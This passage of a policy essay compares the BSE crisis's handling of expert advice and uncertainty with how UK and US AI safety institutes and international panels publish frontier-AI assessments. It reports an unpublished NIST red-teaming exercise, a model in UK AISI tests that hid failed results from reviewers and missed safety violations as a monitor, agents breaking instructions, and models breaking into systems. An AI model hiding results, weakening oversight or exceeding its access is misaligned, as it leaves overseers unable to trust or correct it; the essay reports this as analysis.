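The principles therefore bind ministers only as far as ministers fear a public row. They still offer some protection, because a Home Secretary who dismissed another chair for disagreeing would be breaking the government's own published rules. But they protect only people who are already advisers, so a minister can avoid the row by not appointing critics in the first place. In 2019 it emerged that the Home Office had refused to appoint Niamh Eastwood, the director of a drugs charity, to Nutt's old council after searching her social media posts for criticism of the government.

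### Who approves publications at UK AISI and CAISI

The 2010 principles do not cover employed advisers or civil servants, so they do not apply to UK AISI's staff. A part-time adviser on drugs or food is therefore formally freer to speak than the people who test frontier AI for the British government. The Civil Service Code requires those testers to be honest and not to mislead the public, but it also forbids them to disclose official information without permission.

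Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a rule on who approves its reports, who may edit them or how long approval can take. Outsiders have to infer this from each body's legal position and conduct. UK AISI is part of a department run by ministers and, unlike the Food Standards Agency, has no Act of its own giving it the power to publish. Ministers or senior officials could stop a report without anyone outside knowing it existed. The November letter from UK AISI's directors to the Prime Minister became public because he released it.

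The institute has become more willing to name companies' products. In May 2024 it published test results for five models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but readers could not tell who had made them. The models were already public and the institute did not publish the jailbreaks, so hiding the names probably protected the companies more than anyone else. In its Zero Energy report of December 2026, the institute named the models and admitted its own mistake with the router. Whoever approves its reports will evidently allow material that embarrasses a company or the institute, but there is no comparable example of a report that embarrassed ministers.

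CAISI publishes through its parent agency, NIST, including on the *CAISI Research Blog*. Under a 2008 Commerce Department order, managers had to approve NIST scientists' research papers, but could not base their decision on what a paper implied for policy, budgets or management. This protection did not cover communications that themselves dealt with policy. An assessment comparing Chinese and American models could count as either research or policy, especially when the Commerce Secretary uses it to warn people against foreign AI. If the *Wall Street Journal* was right that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports, CAISI's testers do not have the final say over what it publishes.

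### The study that NIST did not publish

NIST has held back research on AI before. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days red-teaming AI systems, which means trying to make them misbehave. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, which tests AI. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the teams found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report on the exercise. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant noted the timing, January 2025, the month of Donald Trump's inauguration, and told readers to draw their own conclusions.

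*Wired* first reported the story in August 2025, citing sources who said that NIST had held back several documents on AI for fear of a clash with the incoming administration. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department commented for the article. By then the new administration had itself called for more testing of this kind, so the fear may have been misplaced.

NIST did publish some of the programme's work. In November 2025 it released a related pilot study that combined expert red-teaming with automated tests and trials by ordinary users (NIST, 2025). People who worked on the Arlington exercise have also described its design and results.

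The evidence for a political motive is fairly weak, since it consists of anonymous sources and a participant's hint. If the sources are right, nobody in the new administration needed to give an order, because officials guessed what their next superiors would dislike. Such suppression is harder to prove than the editing of SEAC's paper, where an official described the cuts in writing. A list of 139 working attacks would help attackers, which was a legitimate reason to withhold part of the study. But NIST does not seem to have given this reason, and it could have published a version without the instructions for the attacks.

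### The international panels

Experts who do not work for a single government should find it easier to publish unwelcome findings. Two international groups of such experts now assess AI, and both have protected their texts from government interference more strictly than SEAC could.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) belongs to a series that governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel. Australia's nominee came from its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The nominees comment on drafts, as do some companies and charities, but the experts under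 Bengio have full discretion over the content. UK AISI provides the secretariat, so the British government has more contact with the writers than other governments do, but no more right to change the text.

The United Nations has set up a separate panel. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, reports that the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They come from universities, companies, charities and governments. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, states that the panel had full discretion over what to include, so the governments that chose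 its members could not edit its work.

Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and in 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Their approval also makes it harder for them to disown the result. No government can delete a sentence from either AI report, but a government that dislikes the findings can say it never agreed to them.

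Both AI reports also avoid recommending specific policies. This stops scientists from making ministers' decisions for them, but it falls short of the Inquiry's advice that committees should set out the options and what each would involve.

The UN panel calls its report "a broad consensus" and says it does not expect any member to endorse every point. This is honest, but readers cannot tell a claim that 39 members support from one that 25 support. The interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024 handled disagreement better by printing a named dissent, which let readers weigh the Irish nominee's objection that the language might make humanity's outlook seem inevitably bad. Readers should be careful about treating agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel.

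Neither report is very exact about uncertainty. The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. That covers nearly every possibility, and a minister planning for 2030 would want to know which outcome the experts think most likely. The UN panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without giving a probability or rating the evidence.

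The UN panel is clearer where it has measurements. It cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 a year. The panel adds that if this rate continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It states this condition in the same sentence as the forecast. It also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. That statement alone would be as uninformative as SEAC's deleted sentence about guarantees, but the panel adds that agents have already been caught breaking instructions.

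### When secrecy is justified

Nothing that officials cut from SEAC's paper could have helped anyone cause harm. AI assessors do hold information that could, such as a working jailbreak or a flaw in widely used software. They therefore have better reasons for secrecy than MAFF had, and a better excuse for hiding something embarrassing.

There is a security reason to withhold information that would give an attacker a method, but not information that would only lose a company sales or expose a minister to awkward questions. Some information falls in between. The news that a model's safeguards fail 60 per cent of the time contains no instructions, but it would help attackers decide where to try first.

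A deadline can deal with many of these cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Once the flaw is fixed, most of the security reason for silence is gone, even if publication would still be embarrassing. An institute that then refuses to publish should have to give another reason. Open-weight models are an exception because the downloaded copies will never all be fixed, so it is better to publish the warning but withhold how to exploit the flaw.

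Someone outside the department concerned should also be able to check what it withholds. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, can read secret material about the intelligence agencies. When it removes sensitive passages from its public reports, it marks the gaps with asterisks. Readers can therefore see that something is missing and ask why, whereas readers of SEAC's edited paper had no sign that anything was missing.

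Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee does not fully control when its reports appear, because they go to the Prime Minister first. It sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and he did not clear it for publication before that December's general election. The report came out in July 2020. An AI institute with a similar arrangement would need a date after which it could publish without permission.

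## Telling the public what is not known

Few people read SEAC's papers, edited or not. The public learned about BSE from ministers, chief medical officers and the news, and for most of a decade they heard that beef was safe.

After November 1989 an official could defend the claim that beef was safe by saying either that people could not catch BSE, or that they might, but abattoirs now removed the parts of the cow most likely to carry it. Only the second argument was sound, because nobody had shown that BSE was harmless to people. But the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) describes how some statements did not mention what the abattoirs removed, and listeners concluded both that beef was safe and that they could not catch BSE.

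People who had heard that beef was safe, but not about the condition, had no reason to ask sensible questions, such as whether abattoirs were following the rules or what went into a cheap pie.

The Inquiry also found that the government did not conceal new facts about BSE, but never told the public that these facts had changed anyone's view of the danger. The case of an infected cat in May 1990 was on the news within days, but people who heard about it could not tell whether the government's scientists now thought human infection was more likely, or by how much.

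### From "no reason to avoid beef" to "perfectly safe"

On 16 May 1990 Acheson announced that he had checked with the leading experts, who saw no scientific justification for avoiding British beef. He said everyone could eat it safely, including children and hospital patients. That month Gummer, the Agriculture Minister, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of press cameras. In June he told the Commons there was "clear scientific evidence" that beef was perfectly safe, although SEAC had advised that nobody could justifiably say there was no risk.

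SEAC's advice is compatible with Acheson's first sentence. A scientist can think that a risk exists but is probably tiny and gives nobody a good reason to stop eating beef. That is a judgement about what to do, whereas Gummer was making a claim about evidence, and the evidence he needed did not exist. Scientists had the long history of scrapie, which had apparently harmed nobody, and experiments on related diseases that had found little or no infection in muscle. This evidence made steak look fairly safe, but it was much weaker support for the safety of burgers that might contain scraps of spinal cord.

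The claims did not become more careful with time. In December 1995 a retired neuropathologist, Sir Bernard Tomlinson, said on the radio that he would not eat a beefburger. Within days Stephen Dorrell, the Health Secretary, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. That year inspectors had found that nearly half of the abattoirs they visited were breaking the offal rules. Less than four months later Dorrell told the Commons about the ten patients.

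In 1983 British health ministers had similarly told the public that there was no conclusive proof that blood products transmitted AIDS, although doctors already had good reason to suspect it. The Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how the health service infected thousands of patients with HIV and hepatitis, criticised that line. It also repeated in its chronology the BSE Inquiry's finding that false reassurance had contributed to the public's feeling of betrayal in 1996. The 1983 statement was accurate, like much of what ministers said about beef, but patients could not tell from it whether doctors strongly suspected a risk or did not suspect one at all.

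### Leaning into the wind

Ministers and officials believed their own reassurances and thought the newspapers were exaggerating the risk. In their defence, they said they had been "leaning into the wind", meaning that they had overstated the safety of beef to counter the press and leave the public with roughly the right idea.

This defence is stronger than it sounds, because some of the coverage was alarmist. An official who lists every doubt amid frightening headlines may well alarm people more than the evidence warrants.

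Officials who try to offset alarming press coverage may have to understate a risk by a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials think there is a 1 per cent chance that beef is dangerous, newspapers suggest 5 per cent, and readers average the two, giving officials four times the weight of the press. If officials announce their real estimate, readers arrive at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 per cent. To bring readers down to 1 per cent, officials have to announce a risk of zero. If the newspapers suggest 10 per cent, even announcing zero leaves readers at 2 per cent. Officials who reason this way will therefore tend to make absolute claims of safety, whatever they privately believe.

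Shading estimates downwards also works only while listeners don't know about it. Once they learn that officials do it, they will correct for it, and then even an honest low estimate will sound too low.

Leaning into the wind, or reassuring the public more strongly to offset alarming headlines, works only if the press is wrong and officials know by how much. After a cat was diagnosed with a BSE-like disease in 1990, the evidence moved somewhat towards the newspapers' view. But the headlines also became more alarming, so officials reassured the public even more strongly.

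### Scientists who disagreed

Richard Lacey, a professor of microbiology at Leeds, was the best known of the critics. In May 1990 he called for the slaughter of infected herds. He told the Commons Agriculture Committee that if the worst fears came true, Britain could virtually lose a generation of people. In its report that July, the committee dismissed his evidence as "a mixture of science and science fiction" and largely accepted the government's assurances.

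Lacey was right that people could catch BSE from food, and so far he has been wrong about the scale by a factor of many thousands. The MPs had good grounds for doubting his forecast. But they judged all his evidence together, and the public argument shifted to whether Lacey was a reasonable man.

Other critics made narrower points that were harder to dismiss. In June 1988 Tim Holt and Julie Phillips pointed out in the *British Medical Journal* that manufacturers could legally put cattle brain in meat products, and argued against the practice. Their argument did not depend on any forecast of deaths. The government took another seventeen months to bring the offal ban into force.

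SEAC could have published an answer to each of Lacey's claims, saying which it accepted, which it rejected and why, and what result would change its mind. This would have been fairer to him, and it would have shown the public that serious scientists shared some of his doubts, which was presumably part of the reason nobody did it.

### What happened to beef sales

Officials had feared an irrational scare, and the closest thing to a test of that fear came in March 1996, when the government announced the news they had dreaded for years.

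British beef sales fell by about 40 per cent immediately after the announcement, according to a 1998 study for the government by the consultants DTZ Pieda. Most customers came back. The National Food Survey found that households bought about 121 grams of beef and veal per person per week in 1995, 101 in 1996 and 110 in 1997. Purchases had been falling before the announcement, so not all of the decline was due to BSE.

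The officials were right to expect a sharp reaction, but the reaction was not clearly irrational. A family gives up very little by switching from beef to chicken for a few months. If there is even a small chance that beef carries a fatal and incurable disease, it is sensible to switch while waiting for better information. Officials tended to count every lost sale as a sign of panic, so they would have seen panic in almost any response to a warning.

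We also can't infer from shoppers' reaction in March 1996 what an early, candid warning would have done. They were reacting both to ten sick young people and to the discovery that ministers had misled them. A statement in 1990 that the risk was probably low but untested would have involved neither. It might have cost the trade less, or it might have depressed sales for years, as officials feared.

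### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

The Inquiry concluded that "the public should be trusted to respond rationally to openness". This claim is partly empirical, and psychologists have since tested parts of it.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Participants read a short text containing a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read in words that the true number could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of that loss came from the verbal version, and the numerical range hardly reduced trust.

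This is more encouraging for a body that can give a numerical range than for one that can't. In 1990 nobody could honestly have given a margin of error for the risk from beef, so officials would have had to express much of their doubt in words, the format that reduced trust more. The topics tested, such as unemployment, were also less alarming than whether beef was safe to eat, and a single short text can't reproduce months of news coverage.

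For *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed 328 British adults a government representative's announcement about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked. Half read a confident version and half read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then received information that conflicted with the announcement. Those who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government than the others, and their intention to get vaccinated fell more. On both measures, the average losses in the two groups differed by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34).

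If one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of the confident version would show the larger loss about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.12 to 0.56, so the true effect could be slight or moderate. In this online study, the contradiction came within minutes and nobody had died. The effect could easily be larger after ten years of reassurance and a fatal disease, but that is a guess.

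Candour may help most with people who are already suspicious. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), by John Kerr and colleagues, compared balanced and persuasive messages about Covid-19 vaccines and nuclear power. Participants who started out sceptical tended to find the balanced messages more trustworthy.

Together, these results suggest that candour lowers trust a little now but preserves some later if things go wrong. Its average effect therefore depends on how likely things are to go wrong. Suppose candour immediately lowers trust by *a* points, and a later contradiction lowers it by *b* points after a confident claim and *c* points after a candid one. If the chance of a contradiction is *q*, candour preserves more trust on average when *a* < *q*(*b* − *c*). If *a* is 2, *b* is 20 and *c* is 10 (invented figures again), *q* has to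 exceed 20 per cent.

A minister who put the chance that BSE infects people at 5 per cent could therefore have decided, purely to protect public trust, that reassurance was the better choice. People who recommend openness because it builds trust don't often admit this. But even without a human death, an infected cat, a badly run abattoir or a burger with spinal cord in it would each do some damage to a claim that beef is "perfectly safe", so *q* was a good deal higher than 5 per cent. Trust is also not the only thing at stake. Parents who knew that cheap mince was the most likely route of infection could have bought something else, and they were entitled to make that choice even if telling them lowered the government's poll ratings by a few points.

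Research on messages about AI has mostly asked whether warnings about catastrophe distract people from the harm that AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, the immediate problems worried them more than catastrophe did. This is some evidence that the public can handle a frank warning about AI. The experiments did not test whether a government loses trust by admitting how little it knows, or by reassuring people about a model that then does damage.

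### The possibility of BSE in sheep

The Food Standards Agency faced a similar problem almost as soon as it opened. Scientists had shown in the 1990s that sheep could catch BSE by eating a small amount of infected cattle brain, and farmers had given some sheep the same feed as cattle. Nobody had found BSE in a British flock, but the symptoms would have looked like scrapie, so a vet could have missed it.

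The Agency told the public that the risk was theoretical and that scientists did not know whether any sheep were infected with BSE. It did not advise people to stop eating lamb. In 2002 it recommended a precautionary ban on using sheep intestines, which butchers use as sausage skins.

A laboratory mistake soon showed how little the scientists knew. Researchers had spent years examining what they believed were the brains of sheep with scrapie, collected in the early 1990s, and some results had hinted at BSE. In October 2001 it emerged that the samples had come from cattle. Calling the risk "theoretical" had been accurate throughout. An agency that had announced the discovery of BSE in sheep would have had to retract it, and one that had declared lamb perfectly safe would have faced a few months of apparent evidence against its claim before the mistake came to light.

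Britain did not have a lamb crisis like the beef crises of 1990 and 1996. Little can be concluded from this, because foot-and-mouth disease dominated farming news in 2001 and no human cases were ever linked to lamb. Tests have since found BSE in a French goat, and probably in a Scottish one, but never in a sheep outside an experiment.

The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen was less impressed by the Agency's approach. His *BSE in the UK* (2004) traces the government's failure to communicate the risk back to the Southwood report, which did not make clear how its recommendations followed from the evidence. Ministers could not explain the judgement because nobody had written down the reasons for it. On this view, admitting uncertainty is not enough, and the objection also applies to the Agency's advice on sheep. People who heard that the risk was theoretical and that they could go on eating lamb,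 but that intestines should be kept out of food, could not tell how large a risk had to be before the Agency would act on it.

This seems right, and it is a more demanding standard than the Inquiry's. The Agency could have met it by explaining in a few more sentences how much protection the ban on intestines would provide if sheep were infected, why a wider ban was not worth its cost for now, and that finding a single infected flock would change the advice. Such a message takes longer to read, but it gives people specific reasons they can dispute.

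### What the British government said about AI in 2026

British statements about frontier AI became much franker during the autumn of 2026. In September the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions in the Commons after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He could hardly be expected to endorse a stranger's estimate on the spot, but "risks to national security" could mean anything from a stolen database to Hubinger's scenario, so listeners could not tell whether he thought Hubinger was roughly right or badly wrong.

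The UK AI Security Institute was more specific. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, its staff wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. They also wrote that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing a model. The institute added that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

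Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, went further in a letter to Burnham on 29 November. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they described current safety methods as having "significant limitations" and wrote that there was no reliable evidence that these methods would work on more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at greater length, including their admission that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always acts as its developers intend.

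The phrase "no known methods" is about as uninformative as SEAC's deleted sentence about guarantees. The point about more capable systems is more useful because readers learn from it that good test results on today's models may not carry over to next year's. Ministers left this kind of condition out of their statements on beef.

The directors also gave reasons to think the condition matters. Companies already use AI to develop AI, and de Zoete and Burnikell warned that this could speed up progress while weakening people's ability to monitor it. Faisal cites Anthropic's figure that AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

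UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal describes alongside the letter, suggest one way monitoring could fail. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it had to check transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19 per cent of cases, rising to 51 per cent when it could also see the written reasoning of the model it was checking. In 85 per cent of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use may be better or worse than in these tests.

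The directors said they were highly uncertain whether AI would become too capable for humans to control, but the passages in Faisal's article give no probability or date. Hubinger gave a number, which may be wrong but is specific enough for people to dispute.

Some headlines then removed part of the uncertainty, this time making the warning more alarming. The Straits Times kept the word "could", as did Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, which added "soon". In Faisal's headline, AI is already outpacing human oversight. That is defensible as a summary of the October statement about particular practices, but it is stronger than the directors' forecast about control as a whole. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had been just as definite on 18 November, when they wrote that frontier models "are advancing faster than our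 ability to manage the risks".

A shopper in 1990 could act on a warning by not eating burgers. Hardly anyone can avoid frontier AI, because a model that breaks into a hospital's computers will affect patients who have never used it. So candour about AI is useful mainly to voters and MPs who have to judge whether the government is doing enough. They need to know what the institute thinks of the government's policy as well as of the models.

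The letter is only weak evidence of independence, because its warning suited Burnham's announcement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), in which Burnham called for an international agreement, appeared online at 3.14 pm on 30 November. Downing Street published the letter ten minutes later, and the institute also posted it on its own website that day.

Suppose an independent institute would write such a letter in these circumstances 90 per cent of the time, and a compliant one 80 per cent of the time (invented figures). Seeing the letter should then multiply the odds that the institute is independent by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so a reader who began at 50 per cent should move to about 53 per cent. A public warning from the directors that the government's plans for AI growth were making the country less safe would have been stronger evidence. An independent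 institute might have published that warning 50 per cent of the time, and a compliant one 5 per cent of the time. The odds would then rise tenfold, and the same reader should move to about 91 per cent.

The October statement is slightly better evidence, because the institute published it under its own name, with no prime ministerial event that day. But it opens with Burnham's promise to the United Nations, made three weeks earlier, to work towards AI standards, and its disclaimer about requirements spared ministers an argument over legislation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

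None of this suggests that the directors wrote anything they did not believe, and MAFF's officials also believed what they said. But Downing Street chose when the public would see the letter, so readers cannot tell whether earlier letters were equally worrying or whether they will see later ones. If the institute published its view of the risks every six months, on dates fixed in advance, readers could compare each statement with the last and see when the institute's opinion had changed.

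## Revising the message and acting before proof arrives

Ministers and officials were still quoting the Southwood report in early 1996, seven years after it came out. They treated its view that the risk to humans was "remote" as an established finding, though the Working Party had offered it as a provisional opinion based mainly on an analogy with scrapie. The Working Party had disbanded after reporting, so its members could not issue a correction, and SEAC never formally replaced their conclusion with its own.

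### How "remote" outlived the scrapie analogy

The infected cat of May 1990 was an obvious reason to reconsider the official message. On 15 May MAFF told MPs that there was "nothing to link that encephalopathy with BSE or scrapie" and that schools could go on serving beef (Hansard, 1990). One ill cat among seven million was weak evidence and the cause was still unknown, but nobody had yet done the experiment that could have shown a link.

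Over the next few years, researchers in Edinburgh injected brain tissue from sick cats into several strains of mice, then recorded how long each strain took to fall ill and which parts of the brain were damaged. By 1994 they had found that the pattern matched the one from cattle with BSE and differed from those of the scrapie samples they had tested. Other researchers infected a pig and then marmosets, which are primates, by injecting the brain. Those results were less telling, because injection is a much harsher test than eating infected tissue, and marmosets injected with scrapie caught it too.

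None of this proved that people could catch BSE. A scientist might have put the chance at 5 per cent beforehand, and thought such a cat three times as likely if BSE could infect people as if it could not (the factor is a guess). After learning of the cat, that scientist should have raised the estimate to about 14 per cent. A minister could still call that unlikely, so the public would not learn from the wording that the estimate had nearly tripled.

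In 1994 SEAC finished a summary of what scientists knew about this family of diseases. By then, its members thought the risk to people was remote because of the offal ban and other precautions, whereas Southwood's group had called the risk remote before there was an offal ban. SEAC's opinion depended on how well abattoirs did their work, but the summary still used the word "remote" and did not draw attention to the change. Someone who compared the two documents would probably have concluded that SEAC agreed with Southwood.

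The Inquiry's members decided in 2000 that no existing form of scrapie could plausibly have caused BSE. Nine months later, a committee led by the zoologist Gabriel Horn concluded that ordinary scrapie could not be excluded as the cause. Adam wrote in *BSE origins remain obscure, but the epidemic is clearer* that this reopened the possibility of a public health problem with sheep.

### How reassurance weakened the offal ban

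The staff who had to carry out the offal ban heard the same reassurances as everybody else. When a slaughterman saws a carcass down the spine and pulls out the spinal cord, small pieces easily stay behind, and removing them all slows the line. Someone who thinks the cord could kill a customer will probably take the trouble, but MAFF had presented the ban as an extra precaution against a danger that was unlikely to exist.

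While preparing the ban in 1989, officials discussed mechanically recovered meat, the paste that machines strip from backbones. A MAFF note of the meeting described the ban as "a measure of extreme prudence, going beyond what Southwood recommended". According to the note, officials accepted that some nervous tissue would get into the paste, but they judged the risk insignificant and proposed no action. They were treating the Southwood report as an upper limit on sensible precautions, although the Working Party had left out a general ban on cattle brains because it thought MAFF would refuse.

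Even occasional failures to remove all the cord could leave some in most batches of this paste. If 5 per cent of backbones still have some cord attached and each batch mixes 50 of them (invented figures), about 92 per cent of batches would contain cord (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

Local councils were responsible for meat inspection until April 1995, when a national Meat Hygiene Service took over. Unannounced visits that year found 48 per cent of abattoirs breaking the offal rules. The faults included failures to separate or stain the offal properly, so the figure does not mean that half of British beef contained spinal cord. But that autumn government vets found pieces of cord still attached to a few carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat. SEAC then advised against recovering meat from cattle backbones, and ministers banned the practice in December, six years after the MAFF note.

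The Inquiry concluded that people had applied the precautions less rigorously because they did not believe BSE threatened human life. Southwood wrote in Times Higher Education that nobody may ever know whether lax enforcement after 1989 caused a single death. That seems right, because doctors cannot tell which meal infected a patient, and many victims probably ate infected beef before the ban. Ministers could still have told both shoppers and slaughtermen that beef was fit to eat provided abattoirs removed every piece of the spinal cord.

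### March 1996

In October 1995 doctors reported CJD in two British teenagers, who were very young to have the disease. Yet when SEAC concluded the following March that people had probably caught BSE, neither MAFF nor the Department of Health had a plan. Ministers asked SEAC what to do and wanted an answer almost at once, though its members knew about brain disease and very little about running abattoirs.

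SEAC advised that specially licensed plants should debone the carcasses of all cattle over thirty months old and keep the trimmings out of food. Ministers announced this on 20 March with the news of the ten patients. The plan proved unworkable because there were too few suitable plants, and shops and restaurant chains did not want beef from older cattle, even deboned. By the end of the month ministers had banned older cattle from food altogether. They then had to arrange compensation, slaughter and disposal for animals that nobody could sell.

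Given a few weeks, an official could have counted the boning plants and asked the supermarkets what they would buy. Nobody did, perhaps for fear that a leaked plan would make an alarming headline and cause panic, but an improvised policy that collapsed within days was also alarming.

### A procedure for changing an assessment

An assessor can prepare for bad news by listing the assumptions behind a conclusion and naming an observation that would overturn each one. Ministers can then agree, while nobody is under pressure, how they would respond to each observation. For BSE in 1989, part of the list might have looked like this.

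| Assumption | Observation that would overturn it | First seen | Possible agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE infects the same species as scrapie | A natural case in a species that scrapie is not known to infect | May 1990 | Reassess within a month, and meanwhile stop recovering meat from backbones |
| The 1988 feed ban has stopped new infections | BSE in an animal born after the ban | 1991 | Check feed mills for contamination and extend the ban to pig and poultry feed |
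| Abattoirs remove the banned organs | Spinal cord on carcasses that inspectors have passed | 1995 | Stop using backbones for food, and suspend abattoirs that fail twice |
| People do not catch BSE | CJD in unusually young patients, or with a new pattern of brain damage | 1995–96 | Keep older cattle out of food, using plants and money arranged in advance |

The first response is modest because a single cat is weak evidence. Some observations should prompt only a review, while others should also prompt precautions.

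Nobody can think of every observation that might matter, so the assessment also needs a fixed review date and a named person responsible for meeting it. At each review, the assessor should publish the old estimate beside the new one and explain any difference. If nothing has changed, the assessor should say so, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the estimate was confirmed or forgotten.

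Precautions also need review dates, so that they don't lapse because nobody renewed them or continue because nobody reviewed them. The first ban on animal protein in cattle feed was due to expire after about six months, and Southwood recalled that his group had to press ministers to make it indefinite. The ban on eating older cattle had the opposite problem, lasting more than nine years before testing replaced it.

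### UK AISI's cyber estimates

UK AISI has revised one of its main estimates more openly than SEAC did. Its staff rate hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, then find the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80 per cent. They call this the model's cyber time horizon.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it internally cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The new figure was public by May, when Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) discussed it. Hospitals and companies planning their defences may therefore have used an outdated figure for about three months.

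A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold. Models that can do one-hour tasks would reach forty-hour tasks, about a working week, in about three and a half years on the old estimate and about two years on the new one.

Two models that appeared in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, significantly outperformed even the faster trend. AISI wrote that it could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend, and that its curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also gave the old figure beside the new one, so readers could see the size and direction of the change.

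The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. This gives the revision some support, but Lyptus also measured time horizons, so a flaw in that method could affect both results.

AISI has also revised its estimate of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking, which may matter just as much. The gap was four to seven months in its latest tests, down from six to ten months in earlier internal tests. This is roughly how long defenders have between first seeing an ability in a closed model and anyone being able to download a model that has it.

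### What ministers did about it

British policy on what companies may release barely changed while these estimates shifted. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by the institute's findings, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. An MP then asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for losing control of an AI system. Narayan replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was researching it (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*). Research might help ministers recognise such an event, but it does not determine what each minister would then do.

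Ministers did more on cyber defence. Ritchie writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that after Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws, the Chancellor told banks to brace for a major security event. The November Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office has also promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December and ordered a review of every department's defences, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which AI tools may have been used.

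It is hard to attribute any of this to the revised doubling time, because the Mythos results and the attack were much more visible. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Ritchie argues that this promise rested on hypothetical abilities in 2024 but no longer does. In the September letter that UK Parliament published, Onwurah also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

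A new estimate is more likely to affect policy if somebody has decided beforehand what it should change. For example, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre could have decided in 2025 that a doubling time below six months would shorten the deadline for hospitals and water companies to fix known software flaws. The February estimate would then have triggered a specific, fairly cheap precaution without a new argument about whether AI was dangerous.

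### Thresholds and the power to stop a model

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer has extra duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act does not specify a test result that would require the Commission to use this power. Officials could still have only a few days to decide what to do, as SEAC did.

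One government has already stopped a leading AI product, though it used data protection law and was concerned about privacy and children rather than catastrophic risk. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

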